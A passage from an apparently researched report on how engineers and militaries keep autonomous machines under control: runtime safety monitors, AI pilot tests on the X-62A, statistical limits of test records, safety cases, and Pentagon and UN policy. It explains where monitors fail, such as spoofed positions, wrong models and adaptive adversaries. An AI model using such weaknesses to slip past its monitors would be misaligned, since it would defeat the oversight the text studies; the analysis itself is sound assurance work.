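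*d* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

The monitor must switch before the distance falls to the value on the right. At 15 metres a second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, that value is 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres. At twice the speed it is 105 metres. The remote operator from the first section, who needed nine seconds to respond, would have to start responding 157.5 metres away even at the lower speed.

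A real monitor must also allow for the time between its checks. If it checks every tenth of a second, and the untrusted controller might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared between checks, it must switch at about 32.6 metres instead of 30.

Auto GCAS runs a new simulation of the recovery each time because no such short formula exists for a fighter above mountains. Simulation works for complicated machines, but a small error in the starting state affects the result more as the predicted manoeuvre gets longer.

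A monitor also needs a rule for when to give control back. If it did so as soon as the vehicle re-entered the recoverable set, the untrusted controller might immediately push the vehicle out again, and control would switch rapidly back and forth between the monitor and the controller. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its manoeuvre until the danger has passed.

The safety filter can also correct the command instead of switching controllers. It chooses the command closest to the controller's original that keeps the vehicle recoverable. A car would then brake gently as it approached the limit instead of braking hard at the last moment. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) applies this kind of mathematics to Auto GCAS and adds a second filter to keep the recovery within the aircraft's limits.

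### Machine-learning pilots on the X-62A

The Air Force has since had software fly the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that its Test Pilot School uses for experiments. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* reports that in 2023 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began testing algorithms that flew the jet in close dogfights against a crewed F-16. In May 2024 the software flew the jet at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of another jet, with Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall aboard (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

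A safety pilot sits in the aircraft and can take over from those AI pilots (New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*). The school is also developing automatic limits. In April 2026, a test series called HAVE HOLIDAYS tried out improved safety rules that prevent an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits its users have set. The X-62A received another company's AI agent during the same series (EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). Rules that don't depend on how an agent works are particularly useful on an aircraft that many different agents will fly.

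A parallel series, HAVE HEAT, replaced simulated targets with a real one. An infrared sensor tracked a crewed T-38 jet, and an AI agent used its readings to steer the X-62A into position. The agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). This is strong evidence that an AI pilot can act on live sensor data, which is much noisier than a simulated feed. But Lockheed Martin, which made both the agent and the sensor, does not report how often the safety pilot or the automatic limits intervened, so readers cannot tell how much of the safety came from the agent.

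The Have Remy test in late 2025 reversed the roles by making AI the protector. The X-62A received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile, and the AI flew an evasive manoeuvre without any action from the pilot (Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile*, 2026). Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* likens the project to Auto GCAS. The two have a similar purpose, but the evidence behind them is much less comparable because terrain is mapped in advance and, unlike a missile, does not move or react to the aircraft.

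### Where the guarantee ends

The mathematics of the recoverable set applies to a model of the system. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from that model. Auto GCAS has much more to rely on than systems in other surroundings do: a good terrain map, an aircraft whose behaviour engineers have measured for decades, and a fallback that is nearly always safe because there is seldom anything to hit a few thousand feet up.

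A street map shows kerbs and buildings but not a child behind a parked van. The vehicle in the example needs 30 metres to stop. If the child steps out 10 metres ahead, the vehicle was already outside the true recoverable set before any sensor could detect the danger. To stop within 10 metres, it must travel at no more than 7.8 metres a second (28 kilometres an hour). If people might appear 3 metres ahead, the limit is about 13 kilometres an hour. A car that could always stop for anyone who might be hidden would have to drive very slowly past every row of parked cars, so designers have to assume that some of these possible pedestrians aren't there.

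The car must therefore build much of its map as it drives, and a monitor that relies on the main software's map will share any errors in it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex idea to perception, with a separate safety layer that works with the machine-learning layer. According to the paper, duplicating a component does not protect against faults the copies share. The same objection applies to a ship's second GPS receiver.

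The vehicle model can also be wrong on a street. If a wet road halves the braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, the monitor would still switch at 30 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 38 kilometres an hour. Engineers can assume the worst braking they expect, but the car must then keep more than 50 metres clear even on a dry day. A street may also have no place where the fallback of stopping is safe for everybody, since the Waymo cars that blocked fire crews had stopped without hitting anything.

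A small drone in a forest faces many fixed obstacles that no map records. An elevation map may show the hillside or the treetops, but not trunks and branches, which in any case grow and fall. Suppose the drone brakes at 4 metres per second squared after a delay of a quarter of a second. If undergrowth limits its view to 6 metres, it can safely fly at up to 6 metres a second. If its camera detects thin twigs only from 1 metre away, the safe speed falls to 2 metres a second. The drone may well fly for hours at the higher speed without a crash, and its monitor would show it as recoverable throughout.

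Gusts and a snagged leaf can change how the drone responds, much as rain changes a car's braking. Its fallback is also less dependable than it seems. Hovering keeps the drone away from the trees but drains the battery, while climbing may take it into the canopy and landing may put it in a stream. A boat that stops at sea has a similar problem because it drifts. In each case the fallback gives the machine more time but does not by itself leave it in a state it can sustain.

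Contested airspace undermines all three requirements because an enemy is trying to break them. Terrain maps don't show missiles or other aircraft. On 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 went down near Iran, apparently shot by another American fighter (Gordon, 2026, *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*). Terrain maps are also useful only if the aircraft's estimated position is accurate. If a false GPS signal shifted that estimate by 300 metres over a 30-degree slope, the mapped ground height would be wrong by about 170 metres, unless another sensor caught the error.

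If battle damage limits a jet to a 3g pull instead of 5g, the jet needs roughly twice the height to pull out of a dive, because gravity cancels about 1g of the pull and leaves 2g instead of 4g to turn the jet upward. A monitor that still assumed 5g would start the recovery too late.

The fallback may be the hardest requirement to meet. Levelling the wings and climbing avoids the ground, but it can expose a low-flying aircraft to enemy radar. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a combined system, built by the Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners, that avoids both the ground and other aircraft. A missile, however, turns to follow its target. To calculate whether the jet can still escape, the software would have to consider every path the missile could take, which depends on its speed and how tightly it can turn. The enemy keeps those figures secret. If engineers underestimate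 them, the monitor will show that escape is still possible when it no longer is. If they overestimate them, it will force pilots to break off attacks they could have survived, and pilots who notice this may switch it off.

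## How much testing would show that a machine stays under control

In flight tests, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, but a system that fails on average once in every 600 recoveries would have about a 6% chance of producing the same record. Machines that work among people, furniture and traffic need longer trials because they meet more kinds of situations and their engineers have less to rely on than Auto GCAS's engineers, who had a terrain map and a well-measured aircraft.

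*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, University of York, 2026) often uses the example of a robot that delivers small packages around an office. Suppose the robot's owner counts a mission as a failure whenever the operator loses control, with or without an accident, and the robot completes 1,000 missions without a failure.

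### What a clean record shows

Let *p* be the chance of a failure on each mission. If the missions are independent, the chance of *n* clean missions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make such a record only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a robot completes n independent missions under the same conditions without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A thousand missions without a failure therefore show only that the robot probably fails in fewer than 0.3% of missions. At a 0.3% failure rate, a company with 100 robots, each making 20 deliveries a day, would average six failures a day.

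| Failure rate to rule out | Missions needed with no failures | Missions needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases does not prove a treatment harmless, and that reviewers should ask how thoroughly researchers looked for them. Detection matters for the robot too. If its logs record only half of all losses of control, the bound doubles to 0.6%. If a loss leaves no trace at all, as in one of Bollig's machines, a trial of any length proves nothing about it.

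RAND, an American research institute, calculated that a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills no more often per mile than American drivers did in 2013. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) revisits this calculation with its own method, conservative Bayesian inference. In one example, the method reduces the distance to 69 million miles by taking into account the confidence an assessor has before the test.

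In a simplified version, the design evidence makes an assessor 90% sure that the robot fails in at most 1 mission in 10,000. The assessor wants to be 95% sure that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000, and assumes the least favourable case for the other 10%, a failure rate just above 1 in 1,000. About 830 missions without a failure are then enough, instead of 3,000. But an assessor who starts only 50% sure needs about 3,300, so the method no longer reduces the testing needed. The reduction depends on the assessor's initial confidence, which has to come from something other than the test missions.

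### Situations the robot has not met

The owner would also like to know how often the robot will meet something new. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts that Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. In the textbook version, somebody draws coloured balls from an urn and asks how likely the next ball is to be a new colour. The estimate is the number of colours seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws. If 40 kinds of situation occurred exactly once in the robot's 1,000 missions, the chance that the next mission brings a new kind is about 40/1,000, or 4%.

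This is because somebody who had seen only 999 of the 1,000 missions would find the situation in the remaining one new only if its kind occurred once in the whole record. That is true of 40 missions.

The estimate is rough. *NOVA* (2026) gives standard error bounds on the order of 1/√*n*, or about 3 percentage points for 1,000 missions.

If the robot met 100 kinds of situation during its 1,000 missions without a failure, those missions include only 100 first encounters. The 3/*n* rule then gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate for first encounters, ten times the bound for missions in general. Even 3% may be too optimistic, because the kinds of situation the robot has not yet met are likely to be rarer than those it has, and may be harder.

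Somebody also has to decide what counts as a "kind". In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied recordings from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. Sorting one set of recordings by activity gave 14 kinds. Adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78. With still finer sorting, about 95% of the probability fell on kinds with fewer than five examples. The figure was also about 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, though with so few admissions most diagnoses could hardly have appeared five times.

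A team that divides surroundings into fine enough kinds will find nearly all of them unfamiliar. A division is useful if the difference changes what the machine does. For a robot that navigates by laser, glass and wooden doors are different kinds, but blue and green doors probably aren't. The team may not know which differences matter, however. For example, sorting the wolf and husky photographs by breed would not have revealed that the snow mattered.

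### When the figures lapse

Both figures apply only if the next mission comes from the same mix of situations as the trial and the robot still runs the same software. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) lists changes that can violate these conditions, including software updates, retraining, new hardware, a different city and a new season. In an office, a new glass partition could violate them. The old missions don't show how often the robot will encounter the glass, so the 4% no longer applies. They also don't show how the robot will react to it, so the 0.3% no longer applies either.

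*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) restricts its results to the time between significant software updates or changes in the surroundings. If the office robot makes 20 deliveries a day and gets a significant update every two weeks, it completes only 280 missions with each version, so its bound would never fall below about 1%. A fleet of 100 robots would complete 28,000 missions in that time, enough for a bound of about 0.01%. But if they all worked in one building, we could infer little from the result about other buildings.

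If an update only changed the colour of a status light, it would be wasteful to discard all the evidence gathered before it. *Reusing Operational Evidence* therefore develops a cautious method for reusing earlier evidence when an assessor has good reason to think that the change has not made failure more likely. The assessor can still be wrong, as commanders were when they put the Patriot launchers on standby.

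### A safety case for the robot

Because test missions can't support the whole claim, engineers in many industries write a safety case, a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument starts with a broad claim, such as that the robot is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. The team divides this claim into narrower ones until each rests on something a reviewer can check, such as a test report. Hawkins and colleagues provide templates for these arguments and an eight-stage process for filling them in.

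A safety case addresses safety, which overlaps with control but is not the same. If the operator's map freezes while the robot waits harmlessly in a corridor, the operator has lost some control, but the safety case may still hold. An owner who cares about such losses would have to add requirements that cover them.

In the first stage, the team describes where the robot will work and what it will do by itself. The office robot, for example, carries packages, but people load and unload them. The team then lists the features of the building, including what the walls and doors are made of, because lidar may not detect translucent material. But too much detail produces too many combinations. Ten features with four possible values each give more than a million.

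The team also lists scenarios, such as a robot and a person approaching the same corner from different directions. In an open place such as a city street, the list will be incomplete, and any scenario the team misses is dangerous because no one has assessed it. The team can check its list against records from machines in use. The share of scenario types that appear only once in those records would give a rough idea of how much is still missing.

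The second stage compares the actual situation with the robot's estimate of it to find decisions that could cause harm. The first five rows below follow the guidance, and the last row adds the false alarm.

| Object in the path? | Robot believes there is one? | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Go round | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | May block the corridor |
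| Yes | No | Continue | Collision |
| No | No | Continue | Safe |
| No | Yes | Stop and wait | May block the corridor for no reason |

A false alarm can cause a collision as well as a delay. In another example, a car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there, and the driver behind runs into it.

In the third stage, the team writes rules for the whole robot, such as requiring it to sound a warning if a person is present while it is moving. The team may also define a smaller domain for use after a fault. For example, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors could continue at low speed to a safe place. The rules have to make the robot "sufficiently safe", but Hawkins and colleagues leave others to define that phrase. When the Law Commission in Britain asked the public to choose between three standards for driverless cars, none won a majority.

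The fourth stage turns these rules into requirements for each part, and the fifth turns those requirements into a design. Part of a rule's meaning can get lost at each step. "A person is present" has to become a condition that the camera software can calculate, and the software may miss somebody crouching behind a trolley. Backup parts have to differ from the originals, because a matching backup, such as a ship's second GPS receiver, can fail for the same reason as the first.

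In the sixth stage, engineers look for what the finished design could do wrong. They have long checked designs against prompts such as "more", "less" and "part of". For autonomous machines, Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". The second fits the false position shown on the yacht's bridge well. For the office robot, the team finds that the object detector may miss translucent walls and adds a different type of sensor, but the method relies on someone thinking of hazards such as glass.

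### Noticing that the robot has left its domain

All this work applies inside the domain the team has described, and the seventh stage deals with what happens outside it. A machine can be inside or outside its domain, and operating autonomously or not, which gives four states. The main danger is that it crosses the boundary and keeps operating autonomously. Hawkins and colleagues write that a machine should never start operating autonomously while it is outside. The Navy's towed drone boat did that, if being under tow counts as outside its domain.

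The boundary between conditions a machine can and can't work in is often unclear. In one example, a farm robot can work in rain but not in snow. On a cold day the rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and the robot can't tell when it should have stopped. Sensors also add noise and delay, and some conditions have no sensor of their own. A car can use the fast setting of its automatic wipers as a stand-in for the heaviest rain it is allowed to drive in. Under the guidance, this is acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit. As a result, the car will sometimes stop operating in rain it could have handled.

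Like Auto GCAS, the machine must also avoid switching rapidly back and forth at the limit. Its software can treat the machine as outside the limit for a minimum time after each crossing.

Software that learns from data has a second boundary, set by that data, which may not match the first. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the real domain from the software's learned model, which covers only part of that domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on aircraft that land by camera, likewise finds that limits set for the whole system don't always match those of the data. A monitor might confirm that it is daytime, the weather is clear and the right runway is ahead, even though the camera image contains a pattern of shadows unlike anything in the training images.

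Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to catch this by measuring how much each new input differs from the training data. Pal and colleagues point out that such a detector may raise few alarms even when the machine has very little data on many of the situations it meets, because a rare but valid situation can still resemble the training data.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a method that learns the conditions under which an object detector works reliably and expresses them as rules that people can read. These rules define the domain, and a monitor checks them during the drive. An engineer can object to such a rule more easily than to a bare score from a neural network. But the rules can only refer to conditions recorded in the data.

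How well a monitor detects an exit depends heavily on the kind of exit. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) builds a safety argument for automated trucks that drive between depots. Part of the argument depends on the truck detecting heavy snow, and the paper suggests tracking the share of snowfalls it misses. By the 3/*n* rule, the truck would have to detect 300 heavy snowfalls in a row to show that it misses fewer than 1%. A truck that meets ten each winter would need 30 winters. Thirty trucks could do it in one winter, but only if they met different storms. The result would still apply only to snow, not to flooded roads or to exits that nobody had thought to test.

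A machine that detects it has left its domain still needs a safe way to respond. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a monitor that detects weakening brakes but can't determine whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or keep to less hazardous conditions. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research showing that when and how the car stops affects how safe the outcome is. Sometimes the machine can return to its domain, as when a submersible that has sunk too deep rises, but a car can't change the weather when it is caught in a storm.

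Handing control to a person takes longer than many designs allow. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. At 15 metres a second, the car would travel about 525 metres in that time, nearly four times the distance in the nine-second example from the first section.

### What version 1.1 changed

Version 1.1 of the York guidance, dated 27 July 2026, mainly revises the eighth stage, in which the team shows that the machine meets its requirements. In the 2022 version, one log contained both the planned checks and the reasons for them. The team now writes a separate plan and uses the log to record who did what and when, and what went wrong. It must also explain how its tests, simulations and proofs together give enough evidence, and show that it carried them out in a trustworthy way.

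A robot that fails in 0.3% of missions has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 without a failure. If a team runs this 1,000-mission trial ten times, making small changes that don't help, the chance of at least one clean trial rises to about 40%. A report that contains only the clean trial would look the same as an honest one, but a log of every attempt would show the difference.

The revision does not specify how many tests are enough. Hawkins and colleagues ask for a justification that the tests cover the requirements, the features of the domain, the scenarios and the rare but dangerous cases, and they describe providing it as a major challenge. Simulation can supply many more cases, including ones too dangerous to stage with real people, but the team then has to show that the simulation is realistic enough.

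### What a proof can cover

The alternative to sampling is formal verification, in which engineers use mathematics to prove that a model of the machine always has a certain property. Suppose the team wants to prove that the office robot never hits a stationary object. In the model, the robot moves at no more than 1 metre a second. Its brakes take effect after 0.2 seconds and slow it by 1 metre per second squared. Its sensors detect every object at least 1 metre away. With the formula for stopping distance from the previous section, the robot needs at most

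0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres

so it always stops in time. This covers every speed up to the limit and every position in the building, which no number of test runs could do.

As with Auto GCAS, the guarantee holds only while the model matches the real machine and its surroundings. If a wet floor halves the braking, the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop and hits the object. If the object is a glass door, the sensors may not detect it. The proof doesn't apply to a person who steps out of an office, because the person is moving.

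In 2024 Leahy and colleagues, a working group of engineers from industry, universities and government, pointed out that designers cannot model what they don't know about the surroundings, and that the machine may itself change those surroundings. Even a simple rule, such as stopping at least ten feet from a pedestrian, requires the machine to recognise the pedestrian, decide to stop and then stop. Engineers describe these steps in different mathematical terms. They may be able to verify each step separately, but combining the results into a proof about the whole machine is much harder. The group also wants methods for telling whether a machine has left its domain or whether its model of the domain was wrong from the start.

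In practice, engineers can apply proof to a small part with clear inputs and outputs. *ACCESS* (2024) presents a safety case for an underwater vehicle that includes a formal model of its safety controller and proofs about how the controller behaves. Such proofs are valuable because the controller is supposed to act when other parts fail, but they do not establish that the sonar has detected a rock. Hawkins and colleagues (2026) still advise engineers to use formal methods on autonomous machines cautiously and together with testing. A more powerful theorem prover would not remove the need for tests, because engineers have to measure things like how well a machine's wheels grip a wet floor.

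Proof and testing also make each other more useful. Once the team has proved that the robot stops in time if its sensors work, it can test the sensors separately, for example by driving the robot towards 3,000 different objects in a hall. This takes far less time than 3,000 deliveries. If the robot detects them all, the team can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 objects of that sort. If an assessor believes the proof's assumptions, the proof can also justify the initial confidence that makes the Bayesian calculation worthwhile.

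### Confirmation bias

A complete safety case can still mislead the people who wrote it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the criticisms that researchers and engineers have made of the method. One of the York templates shows how this could happen. It begins with the claim that the team has identified all the hazardous scenarios, and the main evidence for that claim is the team's own analysis. People who have to support the claim will tend to look for reasons to believe it, and they may also have a product to sell. Hawkins and colleagues note that the engineers who decide whether a driverless car's risk is acceptable are usually not the people who bear that risk.

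*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter kind of safety case, acknowledges that bias is a natural concern, since the people who write a case set out to support the system. Outside reviewers help, but they tend to get involved late and only occasionally. The manifesto therefore requires the team to search for "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail, and to record each one with the response to it. The team may also write a countercase arguing that the system is unsafe.

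Suppose the robot's case claims that it detects doors reliably, based on 3,000 approaches without a miss. A defeater might be that every door in the trial was made of wood. The team then has to test glass doors or keep the robot away from floors that have them. Either response improves the case by addressing that gap, whereas another 3,000 approaches to wooden doors would only add to the trial count.

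Few published safety cases seem to work this way. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a search of two decades of papers that often found partial safety cases with no mention of defeaters. Companies keep most of their safety cases private, so they may record more doubts than they publish. But a regulator or customer can ask to see the list of defeaters, and an empty list would be a bad sign.

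A team can still only write down the doubts it thinks of. It might list many objections about doors and never consider the lift. Independent reviewers who have worked with different machines reduce this problem, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that design reviewers for high-risk systems may need to come from another organisation. *Assurance 2.0* also warns that too much caution produces long cases full of unnecessary evidence and may lead reviewers to reject good systems.

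It is harder to say whether machines with such safety cases fail less often. The 2026 York guidance still describes case studies as planned. The Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network, has published similar objectives for autonomous systems, which it acknowledges have a stronger basis in theory than in practice (SCSC, 2022). Both sets of guidance may well be sound, but a company that follows them can't yet point to a measured reduction in failures.

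Some of the best objections will emerge during the robot's first months at work, after the York process has ended. SCSC's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems* (2026) covers a system's whole life. Leahy and colleagues go further and suggest that a machine should track the evidence for its own safety and warn its users when a change has weakened that evidence. The office robot, for example, could report that it has met a glass partition and that none of its 1,000 clean missions included one, though someone would also have to verify the software that sends the report.

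## What the Pentagon and the United Nations require as proof of control

A safety case is of little use until someone with authority accepts it, and for a weapon that is usually the armed force that wants to use it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers American autonomous weapons. At the United Nations in Geneva, governments have spent more than ten years trying to agree on international rules. Officials in both places have had to decide what evidence would show that people control a machine that picks its own targets.

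### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a particular model of tank. A Ukrainian drone that finishes an attack on the truck its pilot locked onto would therefore be semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches for and attacks any truck of a certain type would be autonomous.

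The Pentagon requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt, and that it will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. Tests must also give confidence that the weapon is robust enough to keep failures rare and limit their consequences.

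In the Department of Defense's 2012 version, these measures "will ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated. The newer wording is more realistic, because no number of tests can ensure how a machine will behave in a battle, but it doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient. If a weapon attacks the right target in all of 300 trials, we can be 95% confident that it errs less than 1% of the time, but the directive doesn't indicate whether that is good enough.

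Enemies that adapt make such a figure less useful, because they deliberately change the mix of situations. An army that learns how a drone recognises its trucks may disguise them or drive them among civilian ones. Testers can have a team play the enemy, but the team will only try the tricks it thinks of.

The directive defines failure unusually broadly, to include any "actual or perceived" loss of function, so a false alarm counts as a failure. Possible causes include jamming, spoofing, decoys, poor interaction between people and machines, and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The directive adds that keeping failures rare doesn't mean never attacking anything.

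The directive does not apply to unarmed craft, so it probably did not cover the drone boat that capsized its towboat in 2025, although the captain would have been in the same danger whether or not the boat was armed. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy in 2023, told reporters that it does not ban any particular weapon or cover early research and field experiments, according to Breaking Defense.

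### Judgment instead of control

The directive gives no reason for using the word "judgment" instead of "control", but its definitions suggest one. The phrase "operator control" appears only in the definition of semi-autonomous weapons, where it refers to the choice of targets. An autonomous weapon makes that choice itself, so a rule that required operator control over each target would ban all such weapons. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where to send the weapon, for how long and against what, and then have no contact with it until it returns. This resembles the "meaningful human command" that some researchers propose for jammed drones, and it has the same weakness when something unforeseen happens.

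CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations, and that changing it would have been very significant. Replacing "judgment" with "control" would have looked like a concession to campaigners who want a treaty.

Critics object that nobody has defined the phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify it, and the Arms Control Association made much the same complaint. One argument for keeping the wording flexible is that a crew under missile attack can't examine each target, while an officer who sends a drone on patrol can spend an hour studying the map.

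But a test needs a criterion for failure. Reviewers could measure how long an operator had before each shot, what the screen showed, and how often operators caught planted errors. The directive sets no threshold for any of these, so two reviewers of the same weapon could disagree about whether it allowed an appropriate level of human judgment, and nothing in the text would settle the matter.

### Two reviews and several exemptions

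Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces use them. In the second review, the officials verify that training and displays allow operators to exercise judgment, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. They also verify that somebody will monitor changes in the surroundings, the data and the way troops use the weapon. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures later differ substantially from those the officials approved. Much the same changes can make old test evidence invalid.

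The main exemption from the senior review is for autonomous weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. These weapons must target objects, not people, and an operator must be able to intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, seems to fit this description. Other exemptions cover the defence of deployed drones and some non-lethal weapons, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

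The main exemption is reasonable because such weapons act close to the people they protect, their targets are seldom civilian, and an incoming missile leaves no time for deliberation. They still have to go through testing, legal review and ordinary approval. However, under the directive, a weapon counts as supervised if its designers gave operators the ability to intervene. The Patriot crews had that ability, but it didn't help them because they believed what the screen showed.

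Outsiders can't tell how strict the senior review is. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked, a Pentagon spokesperson would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The public therefore doesn't know which weapons the officials have approved, or whether they have ever refused one.

### New orders in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, is meant to speed up the use of AI in defence and intelligence. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. By early December there was no sign of a published update. The Pentagon may have issued one without releasing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine that spring.

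Unlike the directive, the memorandum uses the language of control. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which corresponds to observing a machine and changing what it does. It defines "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's behaviour towards given objectives, which corresponds to setting the machine's task. No term corresponds to predicting what the machine will do. The nearest is "reliability", which means performing as required under given conditions, but a reliable weapon, such as a landmine, can still have unpredictable effects.

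The memorandum also requires "robustness", which includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. This conflicts with the York guidance, under which a machine should detect that it has left its operating domain and respond safely. A commander may well prefer a weapon that keeps working when conditions change, but nobody would have tested it in those conditions.

Another clause requires the government to make sure that no supplier can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without federal approval. One supplier, Anthropic, whose AI runs on the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the department after insisting that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

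The same report describes the targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for what happens in their areas.

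The change from initiating to monitoring matters when an operator is distracted or the link drops, because a system that waits for an objection will then attack, while one that waits for approval will do nothing. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That can be true today without contradicting a doctrine about the future, but it is harder to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode, unless the official did not count Patriot's older software as AI.

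Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has pressed for faster approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo he signed in September on weapons for shooting down drones. Under the memo, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need, and a service may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If approvals need no explanation, an official in doubt has a reason to approve. Hegseth argues that delay is also dangerous, which is plainly true for troops under drone attack.

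The Pentagon will soon have more such weapons to review. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials are setting up a command for autonomous warfare, two months after Hegseth proposed it.

### What the auditors found

On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how closely the Pentagon follows its own advice on AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, the GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different weapon or tool among more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's six principles for responsible AI. Six had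 identified risks in using their system in an operational environment.

Ten answers are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the GAO had picked the projects at random, three out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects. "Don't know" also doesn't mean that nobody will monitor the system, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished it from a binding instruction. However, Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring arrangement before the use of any autonomous weapon that needs senior approval. If an official still doesn't know at that point, the evidence that the reviewers are supposed to check is incomplete.

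Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office that helps projects apply the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April. A council meant to share advice between departments did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials at four organisations told the GAO that they had problems during that time that more collaboration could have helped with. The Pentagon agreed to address staffing and define the council's role, but had done neither by 22 October.

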